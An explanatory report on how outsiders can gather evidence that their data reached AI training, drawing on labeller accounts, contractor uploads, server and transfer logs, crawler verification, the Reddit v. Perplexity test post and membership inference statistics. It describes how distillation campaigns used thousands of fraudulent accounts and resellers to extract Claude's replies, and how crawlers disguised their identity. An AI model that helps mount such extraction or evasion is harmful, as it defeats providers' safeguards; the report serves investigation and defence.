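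The footage also didn't show what the wearer had agreed to. Fortune describes users who opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder points to Meta's terms as another possible route for footage to reach labellers. Under those terms, the glasses' AI assistant automatically processes speech, text, images and sometimes video in order to function. Users can't turn this processing off, and Meta may share the data with third parties. A labeller watching someone undress couldn't tell whether the wearer had opted in, or whether the person in the clip knew about the glasses.

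Much of a lawsuit against Meta rests on the newspaper investigation, so the two are not fully independent sources. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the original complaint cited the newspaper reports to argue that Meta's marketing had concealed the human review. Citing both the investigation and that part of the complaint counts the same workers twice. The complaint also alleges that some workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's anonymisation. Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them.

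Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that 1,108 workers received six days' notice. This shows why contractors need protection. It also affects the evidence, since people who lose their jobs usually lose access to the labelling system. Sama began liquidating in November, according to a letter to creditors reported in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). If Sama kept task records that could confirm or contradict the workers' accounts, an investigator would now have to find out who controls them.

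### Files from past jobs

Contractors who upload files from old jobs know far more about where an item came from than Sama's labellers did. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs*, contractors on OpenAI's project with Handshake AI were asked in a company presentation for work they had "actually done", and for the file itself instead of a summary. Outlook Business adds that they had to pair each file with the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and that OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time.

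A contractor who uploads work from a past job knows which employer the file came from and can describe how they made it. If the upload page gives a receipt, they also have evidence that a particular file reached the platform. The evidence that OpenAI wanted the files for evaluation comes from the company records cited in WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs*.

OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal details before uploading a file and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing". Changing even one character changes a file's hash, so a contractor would need the hash of the version they uploaded, not the original, to match it to the copy in OpenAI's storage. The scrubbed version may also be a poor example of "the company's records". A budget with invented names and figures, for instance, may keep little of the original except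 its layout.

Each contractor decided what was confidential and needed to be scrubbed. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, warned that this approach is risky for AI labs. The former employer may never learn of an upload. If the contractor had kept the file on a home computer, uploading it would leave no trace in the employer's logs.

OpenAI and Handshake AI also worked together on "Project Stagecraft". Digital Today, relaying a Business Insider report of 1 April, says that 3,000 to 4,000 Handshake AI freelancers were writing tasks for it, covering jobs from livestock farming to flying aircraft, and that these tasks did go into ChatGPT's training. A freelancer who saw only the two companies' names could not tell this project from the past-work project.

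Stagecraft's guidelines told freelancers to set up a "job persona" based on their experience in an industry and to write prompts as if asking a colleague for real work, while the past-work project asked for existing files. This difference can help an investigator tell whether a former employer's documents were involved, but a request for real files could be for training as easily as for testing.

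### The Surge AI website list

Business Insider found a spreadsheet of websites that Surge AI, the data-labelling firm mentioned earlier, had left in an open Google Drive folder. The spreadsheet was for gig workers helping to fine-tune Anthropic's Claude. infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians, relayed the story that July.

Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* says the spreadsheet listed more than 120 sites workers could use when writing prompts and answers, including Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic. It also listed more than 50 sites to avoid, including the New York Times, Reddit and the Wall Street Journal. The article's opening says the leak exposed "the data sources used to fine-tune Claude", which overstates what a list of permitted and banned sites can show.

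A worker who was allowed to use the Mayo Clinic's site might have copied a paragraph from it, checked one fact there, or never opened it. The site's text would reach Anthropic by this route only if a worker put it in a prompt or an answer. Showing that this had happened would require the submitted work, ideally with the page the text came from.

The list of barred sites applied to certain workers at one contractor, so it doesn't show what a web crawler collected for pre-training. Reddit was on the list, and it had also sued Anthropic over alleged misuse of its data. Even if that allegation is wrong, a website owner whose site was on the list could not conclude that Claude had never trained on that site.

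Anthropic told Business Insider that it had no knowledge of the list, which Surge had reportedly created independently. If so, the spreadsheet is evidence of the vendor's instructions, not of Anthropic's policy.

### Why "train_prep" is weak evidence

A project name is weak evidence of whether data entered training. Someone may have prepared a batch under the project name "train_prep" for training a model, but the batch may also be a practice set for new clerks, a folder copied from an old template, or a set of claims from rail passengers. Even if the batch was meant for training a model, preparation comes before training, and the developer may have cancelled the run. A name that doesn't mention training is equally weak evidence that the data wasn't used, since nobody could guess from the names "Lily" and "Stagecraft" what either project was for.

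Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 batches at a firm are meant for training a model, and that 60 percent of those, or 120 batches, have "train" in their names. Suppose 15 percent of the other 800, also 120 batches, have the word for an unrelated reason. A worker who sees "train" in a batch's name should then raise their estimate that it is meant for training from 20 percent to 50 percent, which is a large increase but leaves it equally likely that the batch is meant for something else.

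Photographs of the same project name from four more clerks would make it very unlikely that the first clerk had misread or invented it. But they would add almost no evidence about what the name means, because one person probably typed it once and the system then displayed it to everyone.

Records from several workers help much more when the workers saw different things. Suppose a labeller at another company has a task with the same record number and the same odd misspelling as a form the clerk typed. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the two workers have good evidence that the record moved between the companies, whatever anyone called the project. If the labeller's task is also five times as likely to turn up for a batch meant for training as for any other batch, the estimated chance that the batch was meant for training rises from 50 percent to about 83 percent (odds of 1 to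 1 become 5 to 1).

The accounts from Sama fall between these two situations. Several labellers described similar private clips, so a single stray file or one unreliable witness is unlikely to explain the accounts. But they all worked at the same stage, and labellers don't see training runs, however many of them come forward. They may also have discussed the clips with each other, which is why workers should write down what they saw before they discuss it.

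The labelling platform may have its own record of what workers did. Euronews' *Why should big tech know what you’re working on* (2026) reports that Noyb, a European privacy group, is filing complaints about how Scale AI's Outlier platform tracks its 900,000 workers. A platform that tracks its workers closely may be able to confirm or disprove what a worker's screenshot appears to show.

### The clerk's entry record

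The invented clerk at the claims-processing firm can open the entry record for any form they have typed. Here is one, also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 845210 |
| Item | Scan of a one-page water-damage claim |
| Opened | 14 September, 10:14:07 |
| Submitted | 14 September, 10:16:31 |
| Project | train_prep |
| Batch | 0914 (4,800 forms) |
| Instruction | "Type every field exactly as written. Do not correct spelling." |
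| Answer category | Partly legible |
| Second entry | Matched |
| Export status | Exported to AI supplier, 15 September, 02:00:04 |

The record number and the scan identify a single form, which is much more useful than a yearly total. The two entry times are 2 minutes and 24 seconds apart, a believable time for typing a page. The date also shows which contract terms applied. If the firm exported 100,000 forms a month from January, it had exported 700,000 by the end of July, when the amendment took effect. This form therefore went out under the newer terms, which include the "service improvement" clause.

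The clerk might notice the instruction not to correct spelling, because a developer could want realistic mistakes for a model to learn from. An insurer also has good reason to keep a claimant's exact words in case of a dispute. A developer could use "Partly legible" to throw out bad scans, or a supervisor could use it to decide when to ask the claimant for a better copy. "Matched" means that a second clerk typed the same form and the software found no differences, which is ordinary quality control.

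The export time suggests a nightly job. If all 4,800 forms in the batch have export times within a few seconds of 02:00, the system probably sent whatever was in the queue, without anyone picking this claimant's form. The export status names the AI supplier, but it comes from the firm's own system, so it doesn't confirm that the supplier received the file.

None of the fields identifies a model or how the data will be used. The clerk would learn more if the form came back with the supplier's guess at the type of claim and a request to correct it, because that would show that the supplier had received the form and its software had processed it. The correction might be used for fine-tuning, or only to fix a mistake before the firm paid the claim.

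The most the clerk can say from this record is that "On 14 September I typed claim form 845210, and early the next morning our system marked it as exported to the AI supplier, in a batch of 4,800 forms under the project name train_prep." The clerk can quote the project name, which is in the record, but should not add "for AI training" after it. If three colleagues have separately kept similar records, each from a different night, the clerk can add that the system marked forms as exported to the supplier on at least four nights.

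## Reading transfer, server and account logs

The clerk's entry record ended with the status "Exported to AI supplier", which may mean only that an export started. A log can show whether the export finished and sometimes whether the supplier received the data. Software writes a log as events happen, usually one line per event, so logs are normally better evidence than a project name that somebody typed once. But each log covers only the system that wrote it, and no outsider has a log from a training run.

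### Outgoing transfers

When a company's system sends a file, its transfer log usually records the time, the file's name and size, the account that sent it, the destination and a result such as "complete" or "timed out". Some systems also record the file's hash.

Even a "complete" status is only the sender's own record. An acknowledgement, a message in which the recipient's system lists the files or records it accepted, is much better evidence. If the recipient calculated its own hash and it matches the sender's, both companies held the same file. That establishes the "received" link in the chain, but a transfer log can't show what happened to the file after that.

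The destination address alone may not identify the AI supplier, because it may belong to a cloud company that rents storage to thousands of customers. The name of the storage folder is more useful, especially if it matches the set-up instructions that the supplier gave the firm.

Many logs are plain text files that anyone with the right permissions can edit, and a screenshot is even easier to fake. An investigator would therefore want the original file and a second record that the same person could not have changed, such as the supplier's acknowledgement, the byte counts from the firm's network equipment, or an invoice if the supplier charges by the form. Small mismatches are normal. A receipt dated 14 September for a file sent on the 15th may only mean that the supplier's server is in another time zone.

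#### The clerk's 600 missing forms

In the invented case, the clerk's job includes checking the nightly exports against the supplier's acknowledgements. Over the year, the firm sent 1,200,000 forms in 250 batches of 4,800. The supplier's system acknowledged 1,199,400 of them.

If the acknowledgements are authentic, they prove that the supplier received 1,199,400 forms, but not what it did with them. The log would be the same whether the supplier deleted the forms within a week or trained a model on every one. The acknowledgements cover 99.95 percent of the forms, but that figure isn't the probability that the supplier trained on them.

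The supplier did not acknowledge the other 600 forms, one in every 2,000, and the nights they were sent may help explain why. If they were all sent on one night, when the supplier acknowledged only 4,200 of the 4,800 forms, the connection probably broke. If two or three went unacknowledged on most nights, the supplier's software may be rejecting bad scans or duplicates, which would suggest that it inspects each form on arrival. Some of the 600 may also have arrived, with only their acknowledgements lost.

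The clerk needs the acknowledgement for the batch sent on the night of 14 September, not just the yearly total, to show that the supplier received form 845210, the water-damage claim the clerk typed that day. If the acknowledgement covers all 4,800 forms in the batch, the supplier received that one.

### Crawler visits to a website

A web server's log has a line for each request. Each line normally gives the time, the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the page requested, a status code, the number of bytes sent and the user agent (the visiting software's self-reported name).

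In a server log, a status code of 200 means the server sent the page, 403 means it refused, and 304 means the visitor already had a current copy, so the server sent nothing new. The log can therefore establish that a page was delivered to a particular visitor, if the owner can work out who the visitor was. Delivery may be incomplete, however. According to Google's overview of its crawlers, they read only the first 15 megabytes of a file by default.

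#### Checking who visited

The user agent is weak evidence of identity, because anyone can set their software's user agent to "Googlebot". Google lists two other ways to recognise its crawlers, by IP address and by the hostname that DNS (the internet's directory) gives for that address.

To check whether a visit came from Google, the website owner first looks up the hostname for the address in the log. For Google's common crawlers, the hostname should begin with "crawl" or "geo-crawl" and end in "googlebot.com". The owner then looks up that hostname to see whether it leads back to the same address. This second lookup is needed because whoever controls an address can give it a false hostname, but only Google can make a googlebot.com name point to an address. The owner can also compare the address with the ranges that Google publishes. Search Engine Land's *Google explains the use cases for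 its different crawler types* gives a separate address list and hostname pattern for each type of Google visitor, so a genuine visitor can fail the test for Googlebot and pass another.

Searching a log for a crawler's exact name can also miss visits. Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation records that in July 2026 the company corrected one crawler's published user agent, which had a semicolon that the real one lacked. A website owner who searched for the published version would have missed every real visit from that crawler. In November Google documented twelve existing crawlers and fetchers (programs that usually fetch one page for a user) that its lists had left out, so a name missing from the lists isn't necessarily fake. Two of the additions belong to App Engine and Apps Script, services on which Google's customers run their own programs, so a request from a Google address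 may come from one of those customers.

Digital signatures could settle more of these cases. Google says some of its crawlers have been using an experimental system called Web Bot Auth since May 2026. The crawler signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature. An impostor using the crawler's name can't produce its signature. Ordinary server logs often omit signatures, so the website owner may have to start recording them before they can serve as evidence.

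An AI company's crawler can also pose as an ordinary browser. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", and three data-scraping companies. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) quotes a finding by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, that Perplexity had repeatedly changed its crawlers' user agent and the networks they came from. If so, a website owner who searched a log for Perplexity's name would have found only some of its visits.

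Reddit had the same difficulty with its own logs. In January 2026 it noticed that some home internet connections were requesting far more data than a person could read, and suspected that one of the companies it was suing was responsible. Perplexity (2026) replied in a court filing that nothing but Reddit's suspicion tied this traffic to any defendant. Judging by the log alone, that seems right, because scrapers can route their requests through other people's home connections, and the address in the log may belong to a household that doesn't know about the scraping.

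#### Why a visit from Googlebot doesn't reveal AI use

Even a visit that passes every check doesn't show whether Google will use the page to train AI. Google says Search, Shopping, News, Gemini and other products share its crawling system. One visit may serve several of them.

Website owners can refuse some AI uses of their pages by adding a rule for "Google-Extended" to robots.txt. Searching a server log for that name will find nothing, because Google-Extended has no user agent of its own, according to Google's list of common crawlers. Crawlers with other names fetch the pages, and the rule only controls what Google may do with the pages afterwards. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, says the rule covers training Gemini models and "grounding", a form of retrieval, for answers in Gemini and in Google's Vertex AI service.

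If a website owner adds this rule on Monday, Googlebot's visit on Tuesday will look the same in the server log as its visit on Sunday. A dated copy of robots.txt would prove that the owner refused, but the log can't show whether Google respected the refusal.

Other Google names can be misleading too. GoogleOther is a general-purpose crawler that product teams may use for jobs such as one-off research crawls, which might or might not involve AI. Google-GeminiNotebook contains the name of an AI model, but Google classes it as a user-triggered fetcher, meaning that it fetches a page when someone using the product asks for it, so a visit from it is better evidence of retrieval than of training.

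Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, now has a separate switch that keeps a site out of certain AI features in Search. By June 2026, Google had launched it as a test and the UK's competition regulator had made such controls compulsory, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Google states on its help page that the switch "doesn't affect AI training". An owner who uses it and then sees their pages disappear from AI answers has learned something about retrieval, but not whether the pages are used for training.

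*Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged at the end of October 2026 to support a common robots.txt signal against scraping for AI training. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google the signal will also cover grounding in Gemini. Sites that refuse Microsoft's AI use through its older NoArchive or NoCache settings will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch, so a setting that counted as a refusal in 2026 may not count as one later. The new signal should make refusals easier to document, but it won't make Googlebot's visits more informative.

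A confirmed visit from GPTBot or ClaudeBot is more suggestive of training use, because OpenAI and Anthropic use those names for crawlers that collect possible training material and other names for live lookups. Even so, the visit shows only that the crawler received the page, which the developer may have filtered out before training.

### Reddit's test post

Reddit's main allegation was that three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, were taking Reddit text from Google's search results instead of from Reddit. Google's servers handled those requests, so Reddit's own servers could not record them, and Reddit needed a subpoena to get figures from Google's logs.

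The figures in Reddit's complaint are counts of results pages containing Reddit data that each company opened automatically from 1 to 13 July 2025. The counts are about 1.84 billion for SerpApi, 781 million for Oxylabs and 482 million for AWMProxy. The total is 3.1 billion, a little more than the "almost three billion" in the complaint's opening pages. The counts don't show which customer, if any, received each page.

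To connect the copying to Perplexity, Reddit created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach. Within hours, people who queried Perplexity's answer engine got the contents of the post back. Reddit compared the post to a marked banknote. It argued that Perplexity or one of the scraping companies must have taken the text from Google's search results, since it was not available anywhere else.

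The argument depends on the post being closed to everyone except Google. If Reddit's block had a gap, another crawler could have read the post directly. Reddit's description of the test covers only one post and doesn't explain how the block worked. A more convincing test would use several posts and close some of them to Google as well. If only the posts open to Google turned up in Perplexity's answers, a gap in the block would be a much less likely explanation.

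Perplexity argued that Reddit was speculating about who had done the scraping. Reddit's wording leaves this open, since it blames Perplexity "and/or" the other defendants. Perplexity also argued that using search results someone else had scraped would not count as breaking through Google's barrier. This is a legal defence, not another explanation of how the text reached Perplexity's answers. If Reddit's description of the test is accurate, the test is strong evidence that the post went from Google to Perplexity, but weaker evidence of who scraped it.

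#### Why a few hours points to retrieval

The speed of the result is good evidence against training. Training a large model on the post, then testing and releasing the model, would normally take months, while a retrieval system can look up a page in seconds.

Retrieval explains the result much better than training does. A developer could fine-tune an existing model on new text within hours, but this would be an expensive way to keep up with new web pages, and a model that had seen a post once would probably not repeat it reliably.

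Reddit and Perplexity mostly agree about how Perplexity's product works. Reddit alleges that Perplexity puts Reddit's content into a retrieval database and combines it with another company's language model. Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) describes Perplexity as feeding the answer engine "in real time". Perplexity also describes its product as retrieval combined with live search. According to the complaint, Perplexity told Reddit in 2024 that it was not training any AI models on Reddit content.

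After Reddit sued, Perplexity said publicly that it "doesn't train foundation models!", as quoted in Banner Witcoff's *Reddit Sues Perplexity Alleging Illegal Scraping of Google Excerpts* (2025). Foundation models are large general-purpose models, so this denial doesn't cover fine-tuning someone else's model. Perplexity's 2024 statement to Reddit was broader.

A post that first appears in an answer after half a year may still have come from retrieval rather than training, because a search system may take months to find an obscure page. Retrieval today also doesn't rule out training later, because a company can keep the pages it retrieves and add them to a training set. Testing for later training would require planting strings and looking for them in a trained model with its search tools switched off.

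Citation counts have similar limits. Reddit says that after it demanded in May 2024 that Perplexity stop scraping its content, Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as much. An outside observer guessed that the two companies had signed a licensing deal. Reddit says there was no deal, so the observer was right that Perplexity was using more Reddit content but wrong about why.

MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main claims go ahead on 31 July. At that stage the judge had to assume that Reddit's factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not confirm the test. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) sets out the surviving claims, which concern getting past Google's barrier against automated visitors. Reddit can win on them without proving that anyone trained a model. SerpApi says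 it strongly disagrees with the allegations. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, the case was still going in early December without AWMProxy, which Reddit has been unable to find.

### Use of an AI service through accounts

A provider's service log can record the account, time, IP address, payment method, prompt and reply for each request. Transfer and server logs usually leave out the content of what was sent.

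Users can see a small part of what the provider logs in their chat history. If an employee pasted a claim form into a chatbot and the reply mentions the burst pipe described in the form, the provider's system must have received the form. An official export of the account's data is better evidence than a screenshot, and the provider's own log could confirm that the form was received. Like the other logs, these records can show at most that the provider received the form, not that it was used in training.

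#### Anthropic's account of rivals copying Claude

In an unusual case, an AI developer was the outsider trying to work out how other companies had trained their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, so that they could train their own models on Claude's replies.

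| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic attributed them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, signs from the computer systems used, and timing that matched its public product plans |

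Metadata here means the details that accompany a request, excluding the prompt. Anthropic attributes about four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1 percent to DeepSeek, so "three companies took 16 million replies" is a misleading summary of what it alleges about DeepSeek.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, and that in some cases other companies in the industry had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. It did not publish the underlying logs. The companies behind the campaigns reached Claude through resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some exchanges from a suspicious account could therefore belong to somebody else, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated them when counting.

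The logs are good evidence that Claude's replies reached these accounts. Anthropic also had to interpret what the prompts were for to conclude that the companies trained on the replies. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce ready-made examples for teaching a model to reason. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, as an automatic grader does during training. These prompts are weaker evidence of training because companies also use graders in ordinary testing. Anthropic says only that the purpose of DeepSeek's prompts about politically sensitive subjects was "likely" to train its models to avoid those subjects.

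MiniMax is the only case in which Anthropic cites evidence of training from outside the logs. Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans, and says it caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model being trained. The logs also show that when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that was only comparing products would hardly need 13 million exchanges. MiniMax therefore probably trained on at least some of the replies, but only its own records could show which ones it kept.

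The post includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, and they appear not to have replied publicly to these particular accusations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the accusations the same day, but it relayed Anthropic's statement, so it is not a second source. Anthropic's account also warrants caution because the company is the injured party and uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it has long supported.

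Anthropic says the three companies wrote most of the prompts in the 16 million exchanges to copy abilities such as coding and using software tools, so the total is also not a count of leaked company records. A claims clerk's worry would be much closer to Anthropic's separate accusation, described earlier in this report, that rivals had fed their own users' conversations into Claude.

### Missing logs, short retention and encryption

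A missing log entry is weak evidence that nothing happened. Somebody may have switched logging off, or the event may have happened on a system the log doesn't cover. Many websites use a content delivery network, which stores copies of their pages and sends them to visitors. A crawler can collect a page from one of those copies without the website's own server recording a visit. A developer can also download pages that somebody else crawled, without its own crawler visiting the site.

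A second log can help explain a gap. If the clerk's transfer log covers 249 of 250 nights but the firm's network equipment recorded the usual amount of data leaving on all 250, the firm probably made the transfer on the missing night and lost the entry.

Systems often delete old logs to save space. Suppose the clerk's firm keeps detailed transfer logs for 90 days. By 1 January, the oldest entry would date from early October. The entry for form 845210, sent on 15 September, would be gone, along with those for about three quarters of the year's forms. The running total on the export screen might survive, but nobody could use it to trace a particular form. Backups, monthly reports and invoices often last longer. The supplier may delete its logs on a different schedule, so it's important to ask both companies early to preserve what they have.

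Encryption hides the contents of a transfer from anyone watching the network, including the firm's own network staff, but their equipment can still record when data left, where it went and roughly how much there was. The amount can suggest what the firm sent. The typed text of 4,800 forms comes to about 4.8 megabytes, at 250 tokens per form and about four characters per token. Adding a 200-kilobyte scanned image to each form would add 960 megabytes. A nightly transfer of about 5 megabytes would therefore suggest that the firm sent only the typed text, and one close to a gigabyte that it sent the scans too.

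The file's size can't show whether the firm removed the claimants' names first, because a file with codes in place of names is about as large as the original. Somebody would have to open an unencrypted copy to find out. The firm may have kept one, and the supplier could decrypt the copy it received.

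## Testing a finished model for signs of the data

Logs can show a file's path as far as the developer's storage. A test of the finished model starts at the other end of that path, and the tester needs only access to the model from the developer. The tester looks for behaviour that would be surprising if the developer had not trained the model on the records, such as an answer that resembles them, a long passage that repeats them, or an unusually high probability for the words in them.

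| Test | What the tester needs | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar answers | The model's replies | Any chatbot |
| Extraction (long reproduced passages) | The model's replies, with web search and file lookup switched off | A downloaded model, an API, or a chatbot that lets users switch those tools off |
| Membership inference (word probabilities) | The probability the model gives to each token of a text that the tester supplies | A downloaded model, or an API that scores supplied text |

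Some APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model, return only text or give probabilities only for words the model wrote itself. Neither lets a tester score a document the model didn't write. Membership inference is therefore easiest on models whose weights anyone can download, and often impossible on a chatbot.

Testing can also contaminate the evidence, because a provider may later train on a claim form that a tester pasted into its chatbot. Running a downloaded model on the firm's own computer avoids this.

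### Similar answers and the CRISPR-like discovery

People tend to notice similarity first, and it is the weakest of the three signs. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) mentions authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their book as evidence. A model could learn to do that from the book's Wikipedia page without training on the book.

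A dispute in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret even a close match. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits a biological discovery to Claude, working with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. In viruses that infect bacteria, they flagged a known type of enzyme beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, and nobody yet knows what it does.

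Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the team there had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing the work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, says the team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre told the Times of a concern that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

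Mestre did not say that this had happened. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), which draws on a CNN interview, reports that Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and said there was no way to demonstrate it, but thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggested. Even so, Mestre is giving up Claude altogether, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a news site's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

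Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. If accurate, the statement rules out the route that worried Mestre. It also goes further than her concern required, because it covers all user transcripts. Anthropic's consumer terms allow training on some conversations when the user has agreed, but the statement is consistent with those terms if Anthropic did not use that permission for the model that ran the search. An outsider can't check which conversations, if any, went into that model.

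The match itself adds little evidence, because it has several ordinary explanations. The repeats are in the viruses' DNA, so two teams studying the same viruses closely could both find them. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that "many of us know about these systems". People may also have steered the work, since Anthropic's technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which its authors directed the analysis.

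Suppose somebody starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the developer trained on a team's notes. If a match like this is 90 percent likely with such training and 60 percent likely without it, seeing the match should raise the suspicion only to about 14 percent. (These figures are invented.)

A match in an arbitrary detail would be much stronger evidence. Mestre's team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages, unusually large viruses, where Mestre first found them. Nothing in the DNA would lead a model to that word. If Claude's reports had used it, and the nickname had never left the team's private files and chats, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Similarly, a model that repeats an odd misspelling by an insurer's clerk may have learned it from that insurer's records, whereas knowing that burst pipes damage kitchens would not suggest that it had seen them.

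### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Training a model on a text should make that text slightly easier for the model to predict. Membership inference is a statistical test that uses this difference to guess whether a given text was in the training data. A common score is perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well.

Predicting a text well does not prove that a model trained on it, since a model will also predict a standard privacy notice well if it trained on a thousand similar ones. The tester has to show that the score is unusual for a model that did not train on the text. Zhang and colleagues make this precise by imagining that the developer collects a document, then flips a coin to decide whether to include it in training. The null hypothesis, the assumption the tester tries to reject, is that the developer left the document out.

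The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags a document the developer did not use. It is written Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | H₀], where f is the model, x is the document, T is the score, S is the range of scores that the tester treats as a flag, and H₀ is the null hypothesis that the developer did not use x. The probability is over repeated training runs, because chance in training makes two runs on the same data produce slightly different models.

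A test with a low false positive rate can still flag mostly documents that the developer never used. Suppose a company tests 10,000 documents, of which the developer used 10 percent. If the test detects 5 percent of the used documents and has a false positive rate of 1 percent, it will flag about 50 used documents and 90 unused ones.

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 1,000 | 50 |
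| Not used | 9,000 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 140 |

Only 50 of the 140 flags, or about 36 percent, are correct. If the developer had used half of the documents, the same test would give 250 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so about 83 percent would be correct. If the developer had used none, the company would still have about 100 flagged documents to show a journalist, all of them flagged wrongly. These figures also assume that the company knows the false positive rate.

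### Why the false positive rate is hard to know

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for ordinary data and a commercial model, no outsider can put a reliable upper limit on the test's false positive rate, which is how often it flags a document the model wasn't trained on. Measuring this rate directly would mean training the model many times without the document and counting how often the test still flags it. An outsider doesn't have the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and even with both, repeatedly training a large model would cost far too much.

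Testers usually estimate the false positive rate by running the test on texts that the developer cannot have used and calculating the share it flags. This measures how one model treats many documents, but the true rate for a particular document is the share of models trained without it for which the test would still flag it. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain article would predict it well, while none would predict any other unused article well. The usual method would give a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for that article is 50 percent.

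Finding suitable unused texts is a separate problem. The easiest ones to find were written after the developer stopped collecting data, but these mention events, people and products that earlier texts don't. A model may predict an article from 2016 better than one from 2023 because its training data contained more about 2016, even if it included neither article. Zhang and colleagues say that existing tests become largely ineffective once researchers remove such differences.

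Narrowing the gap in time between the documents being compared helps, but it weakens the test. Researchers compared scientific papers from the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after, and the two sets looked alike. But a February 2023 cutoff is only the date of the newest training data, and the developer may have downloaded the scientific papers a year earlier. None of the tested papers would then be in the training data, and the test would miss the older ones that were. Stated cutoff dates can also be wrong, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data may be newer than the official date.

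Another approach compares how well the model predicts a published text with how well it predicts drafts that the author kept private. The objection is that publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every Harry Potter book from its training data, the model would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and news about Harry Potter. The test would therefore flag a book that the developer had left out.

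This last objection is much weaker for confidential company records, since people rarely write publicly about something like an individual insurance claim. The other problems remain, and company records add another because they often closely resemble each other. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests on image-recognition models often flagged images that were not in the training data but resembled images that were. Among these similar images, the false positive rate was up to several thousand times higher than across the whole dataset.

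Rezaei and Liu describe a hypothetical court case in which an investigator presents a list of flagged records and a low false positive rate. The developer responds with similar records that everyone agrees it never used, the test flags those too, and the judge dismisses the case. Rezaei and Liu compare this to firearm matching, where the error rate rose from 0.02 percent to 1.5 percent once researchers stopped guaranteeing that the right gun was among the samples. They conclude that such a test can guide an investigation but shouldn't be the only evidence that a developer used a particular record.

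### A framework with guarantees, and what it assumes

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) offers tests with mathematical limits on their error rates. The tester splits each document into chunks and calculates several scores for each chunk. One score is perplexity, and another uses only the tokens the model predicted worst, since a model that does well even on those may have seen the text before. The tester then combines the scores, using weights set from a small group of documents already known to be in the training data or not.

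The tester then compares each chunk with chunks from documents known not to have been in the training data, and combines the results in a way that lets a few strongly suspicious passages count heavily. A plain average could bury one memorised page in a long report. Finally, the tester compares the whole document's score with the scores of a separate set of unused documents:

p = (1 + number of unused documents that score at least as high) ÷ (number of unused documents + 1)

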